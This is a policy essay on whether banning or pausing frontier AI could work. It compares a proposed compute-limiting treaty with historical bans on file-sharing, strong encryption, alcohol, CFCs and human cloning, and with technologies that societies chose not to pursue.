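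Another weakness has appeared since they wrote the plan, which concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models didn't seem likely to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that if AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people used finished models, which would require more invasive monitoring. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, the treaty as drafted is probably too weak, and a stronger version would be even harder to accept.

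*Would it require too much surveillance?* Governments would track chips, inspect private data centers, question scientists and forbid them to publish or teach some of what they know. In the United States, limits on publishing and teaching would raise the same free speech problem as the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse such powers, but reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivaled power. They also propose narrow rules, openness and shared international control. Their reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the danger is remote and the surveillance would start immediately.

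The proposal acknowledges that a halt would sacrifice useful advances and hurt investors. It would allow exceptions for narrow systems, such as those for medicine and self-driving cars, and argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the remaining losses. The 10²⁴ limit on training compute is also less restrictive than it sounds. It is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, but a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 far outscores GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index after using about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4. The greater loss would be the general-purpose models that nobody has built yet, whose value is very hard to estimate. A patient whose disease one of them might have cured would lose that chance of a cure, even if the treaty was right for everyone else.

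## How have earlier bans on widely used technologies fared?

People who think a ban on AI would be hopeless often cite file-sharing or Prohibition, when the United States outlawed the sale of alcohol, while those who think a ban could work prefer the treaty that almost eliminated ozone-depleting chemicals. These precedents ended very differently, so we need to ask what the successful bans had in common and whether AI shares it.

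### Napster and Grokster

Napster, released in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers without paying. The songs stayed on users' computers, but Napster's servers held the index of who had which song. Tens of millions of people were using it by early 2001.

Record companies sued Napster, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel granted a preliminary injunction in July 2000. An appeals court then told her to narrow it, so the new version required the record companies to identify each song and at least one file containing it, and Napster to find and block those files. Users got around the filter by changing the file names. The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002) recounts that Patel appointed a technical adviser, held several hearings, and decided after three months that Napster was still not complying well enough. The company had switched off file transfers to install a better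 filter, which recognized songs by their sound. Patel ordered it to keep transfers off until the filter worked almost perfectly, saying, "The standard is, to get it down to zero." The appeals court upheld her order in March 2002, and Napster filed for bankruptcy that June.

The order against Napster was about as successful as a plaintiff could hope for against one company. A judge could treat a hosted AI model the same way, by keeping it offline until its maker showed that a safeguard worked. But many of Napster's users moved to Kazaa, Grokster and similar programs, which connected people's computers directly and had no central index for a judge to switch off.

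In June 2005, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Grokster could be liable for its users' copying because it had encouraged them. That November, Grokster agreed to shut down, stop distributing its software and accept a permanent injunction, according to InternetNews' *Grokster Settles Up, Closes Down*. It also agreed to pay $50 million, Stereophile's *Grokster Gone, RIAA Gloats* reported. But people had already downloaded well over 100 million copies of Grokster's and its co-defendant's software, according to the Court's opinion in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster couldn't stop people from using the copies they had, the Wall Street Journal observed, as quoted in Collier's *P2P service shut down* (2005).

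An average of 9.2 million people were logged on to file-sharing networks in October 2005, up from 6.3 million a year earlier, according to CDRinfo's *Grokster Loses File-Sharing Case*. File-sharing thus grew by almost half in a year that included Grokster's defeat in the Supreme Court. The count was taken just before Grokster closed, so it doesn't measure the effect of the closure. Grokster was also a poor test of a ban because it had been losing users to newer programs for years.

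File-sharing eventually declined. The market research firm NPD estimated that 33 million Americans used file-sharing networks to download music in 2005, and 21 million in 2012. Nearly half of the people who had cut back said they were using free, legal streaming services instead. Lawsuits probably contributed, since a court order closed LimeWire, then the most popular program, in 2010. The lawsuits also gave music companies more bargaining power with the new legal services. But legal alternatives took years to have much effect. Legal digital sales tripled in the first half of 2005, while file-sharing was still growing.

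### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use it within the country but needed a license to export it, and the government generally approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French computer scientist found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key, which Americans could already buy, has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

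US export rules on encryption covered software that anyone could copy. Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters also published the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not restrict printed books, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer.

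In 1995, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the government for the right to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. Judge Patel ruled that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one, that requiring a license to publish the program was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Someone who wanted to publish model weights could cite that decision, although programmers don't read weights to understand each other's ideas, as they do source code.

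The rules of 2000 let companies export most consumer encryption products of any strength after a one-time review, except to a few countries such as Iran. By then the controls had largely lost their purpose. In 1999, researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on access to frontier AI, concludes that the controls failed. It compares encryption software with open-weight models because people can copy both at almost no cost.

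*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) says the same controls succeeded in slowing the spread of encryption to hostile states. This has some merit, because the rules did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years. Foreign customers got weakened versions of American web browsers, and in 2015 researchers found that roughly a third of secure websites still accepted weak export-grade keys. But a government or criminal who cared about secrecy could easily get something better, so the controls seem to have worked best on people who weren't trying to evade them.

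### Alcohol

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. The illegal trade left no reliable sales figures, so the economists Miron and Zwiebel used deaths, mental health records and crime statistics to estimate consumption in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*. They found that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first, then rose to 60–70% within several years. It hardly changed immediately after repeal, which suggests that by then the law was doing little to reduce drinking.

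Later estimates are less favorable to Prohibition. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that it had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that state bans barely affected deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, but that the national ban reduced them by 10–20%. They also suggest that federal restrictions before 1920 may have contributed to an earlier fall in these deaths. If so, a simple comparison of the years before and after 1920 overstates Prohibition's effect. Cirrhosis deaths are also an imperfect measure of drinking, because the disease can take many years to develop. Prohibition probably reduced drinking, but by how much is still uncertain.

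Prohibition also shifted drinkers from beer to spirits. Beer is bulky and hard to hide, so its price rose by more than 700%, while the price of spirits rose by 270%, according to the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*. (Cato campaigns against drug prohibition, but the price figures come from Irving Fisher, an economist who supported the alcohol ban.) A ban on AI would also push people toward whatever was easiest to hide, which would be a small model on a home computer. Unlike spirits, which are stronger than beer, that model would be much weaker than the hosted models it replaced, but it might have no safeguards.

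### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974, two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the protocol as a precedent for AI because CFCs, like some AI systems, harmed people who had no part in making or using them.

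The Montreal Protocol began with a plan only to halve CFC production by 1998. Governments tightened it as the evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved, until rich countries had to stop almost all production by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to pay for the change. Members also agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty, and the UN Environment Programme estimates that about 99% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

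Few companies had to change what they made. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it could sell the replacements. Violations could also be detected by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

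Under the treaty, governments restricted new production and let people keep their old refrigerators until they wore out. A similar approach to AI would stop companies from training or publishing new models but leave existing copies alone. Saved models don't wear out, however. They only become less useful as newer models appear, and a ban might keep newer models from appearing.

### Human cloning

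In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Karpf writes in *The myth of technological inevitability* that WIRED magazine spent the next five years presenting human cloning as the future. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Nathan Myhrvold, argued in the magazine that fear of clones was "just another form of racism". Almost thirty years later, nobody has proved they cloned a person.

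The law is only part of the reason that no one is known to have cloned a human. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, and the UN's 2005 declaration on the subject is not binding. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and few doctors would accept that failure rate with human pregnancies. A scientist who tried would probably also lose their career, and most people who want a child have better options.

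Cloning also differs from the other four cases because no company was selling it and no voters relied on it, so nobody had to give anything up. That makes it a poor precedent for withdrawing ChatGPT, but a more useful one for preventing systems that nobody has built yet.

### What the successful bans had in common

| | File-sharing | Strong encryption | Alcohol | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Human cloning |
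|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | One company at first, then millions of users | Hundreds, in many countries | Many thousands, including home brewers | Few, mostly large chemical companies | Almost none |
| Ease of copying | Very easy | Very easy | Fairly easy | Hard without a chemical plant | Very hard |
| Lawful substitutes | Poor at first, later good | Poor | Poor | Good within a few years | Good for most would-be parents |
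| Ease of detection | Easy for Napster, hard for millions of users | Very hard | Easy for breweries, hard for homes | Fairly easy | Uncertain |
| Agreement among governments | Wide on copyright, weak on enforcement | Weak | Weak | Universal in the end | Wide, but with no global treaty |
| Result | Companies closed; the practice grew, then declined | Government dropped most controls | Drinking fell, then partly recovered; repeal | About 99% phased out | No confirmed case |

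The bans on CFCs and cloning were the two clear successes. Both technologies had few suppliers, were hard to copy and had good substitutes, and governments widely agreed on the bans. The 737 MAX grounding had several of the same advantages, since one company made the plane and nobody could copy it or fly it unnoticed.

Five cases can't prove a rule, however. If a feature had no effect on success and a coin toss decided whether each case had it, it would still match all five outcomes one time in 32. With five such features, there is about a 15% chance that at least one matches. The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because people remember spectacular failures and successes, and anyone filling in a table like this already knows how each ban ended. Other bans also complicate the pattern. For example, almost all governments agree on banning recreational cocaine, yet the trade is thriving.

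The changes within file-sharing are better evidence than the comparison between cases. When users moved from Napster to Grokster, the songs and the copyright law stayed much the same, but Grokster had no central index, and closing the company achieved far less. File-sharing later declined when good substitutes arrived, although copying was still as easy. These changes suggest that central control and substitutes both matter, but they can't show how much.

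### Hosted models and small downloadable ones

AI looks very different on these features depending on where the model runs:

| | Hosted frontier models | Small downloadable models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese | Anyone who has a copy |
| Ease of copying | Hard while the weights stay secret | Very easy |
| Lawful substitutes | Older or weaker models, for most tasks | Hosted models, except for people who want privacy or no safeguards |
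| Ease of detection | Fairly easy, because they need large data centers | Very hard if the model runs offline |
| Agreement among governments | Very little so far | Very little so far |
| Closest precedents | Napster and CFCs | Grokster and encryption |

A hosted model is like Napster because users depend on servers that a company controls. The industry behind it also resembles the CFC industry. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Chip production is concentrated too. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers the chip supply chain a significant source of leverage for governments. (He works at Anthropic but was writing for himself.)

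The comparison with CFCs is weakest on substitutes and international agreement. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, but a company that wants the most capable AI model can't get the same advantage from last year's. The United States and China also have no agreement on AI like the Montreal Protocol. If one government acts alone, it may encourage others to build their own systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares the June order against Anthropic with American control of GPS, the satellite navigation system. The mere possibility of being denied access helped persuade Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou, at great expense.

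Small downloadable models are much more like encryption software and Grokster's program, because saved copies keep working after the supplier is stopped. Peter Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates five of them, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse, and widespread untracked chips as difficult to reverse.

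A hosted model can also become downloadable if its maker publishes the weights or a thief steals them. Peter Barnett adds that researchers are learning to spread a training run across many small sites, and he cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If those trends continue, even training a powerful model could become hard to police, more like home brewing than CFC production.

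### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

The best precedents for AI systems that don't exist yet may be technologies that people could have developed but didn't. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists many that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, including nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. She also cites vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

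Grace also argues that the economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing huge numbers of people and no one was trying to stop penicillin.

Her research group, AI Impacts, has tried to estimate what societies gave up. In AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, three cases have received a closer look:

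| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that became national, and accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards, which face more blame for harm in a trial than for delay |

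These are very rough estimates, with a tenfold range. The group looks specifically for cases where people resisted a valuable technology, so its list can show that restraint happens but not how often it succeeds. CFCs and human genetic engineering are on a longer list that the group has not investigated.

Sceptics reply that few of these technologies offered anything like the commercial or military advantages of AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that societies can easily restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They accept human cloning as an exception, but say cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate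 all work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that automation is inevitable.

Their point about incentives is still a good one. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but a company that cooled the planet couldn't easily charge everyone who benefited, whereas OpenAI can charge its subscribers. The total value of a technology is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to restrain, unless the people who could develop it would capture that value. Faster vaccine trials are a better counterexample, because drug companies could have sold the vaccine sooner. But a delay of some months is much easier to accept than giving up the product.

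The two sides disagree less about delay. Barnett and his co-founders concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, but not forgo it entirely. Grace thinks people are too quick to treat temporary delays as worthless, and Carlsmith argues that even temporary restraint could make a significant difference if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

Nuclear weapons are also a less discouraging precedent than the sceptics suggest. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many more could have built them. Inspections, export controls and allies' promises of protection all helped. But these measures have worked far better on countries without the bomb than on countries that already had it. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them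 up.
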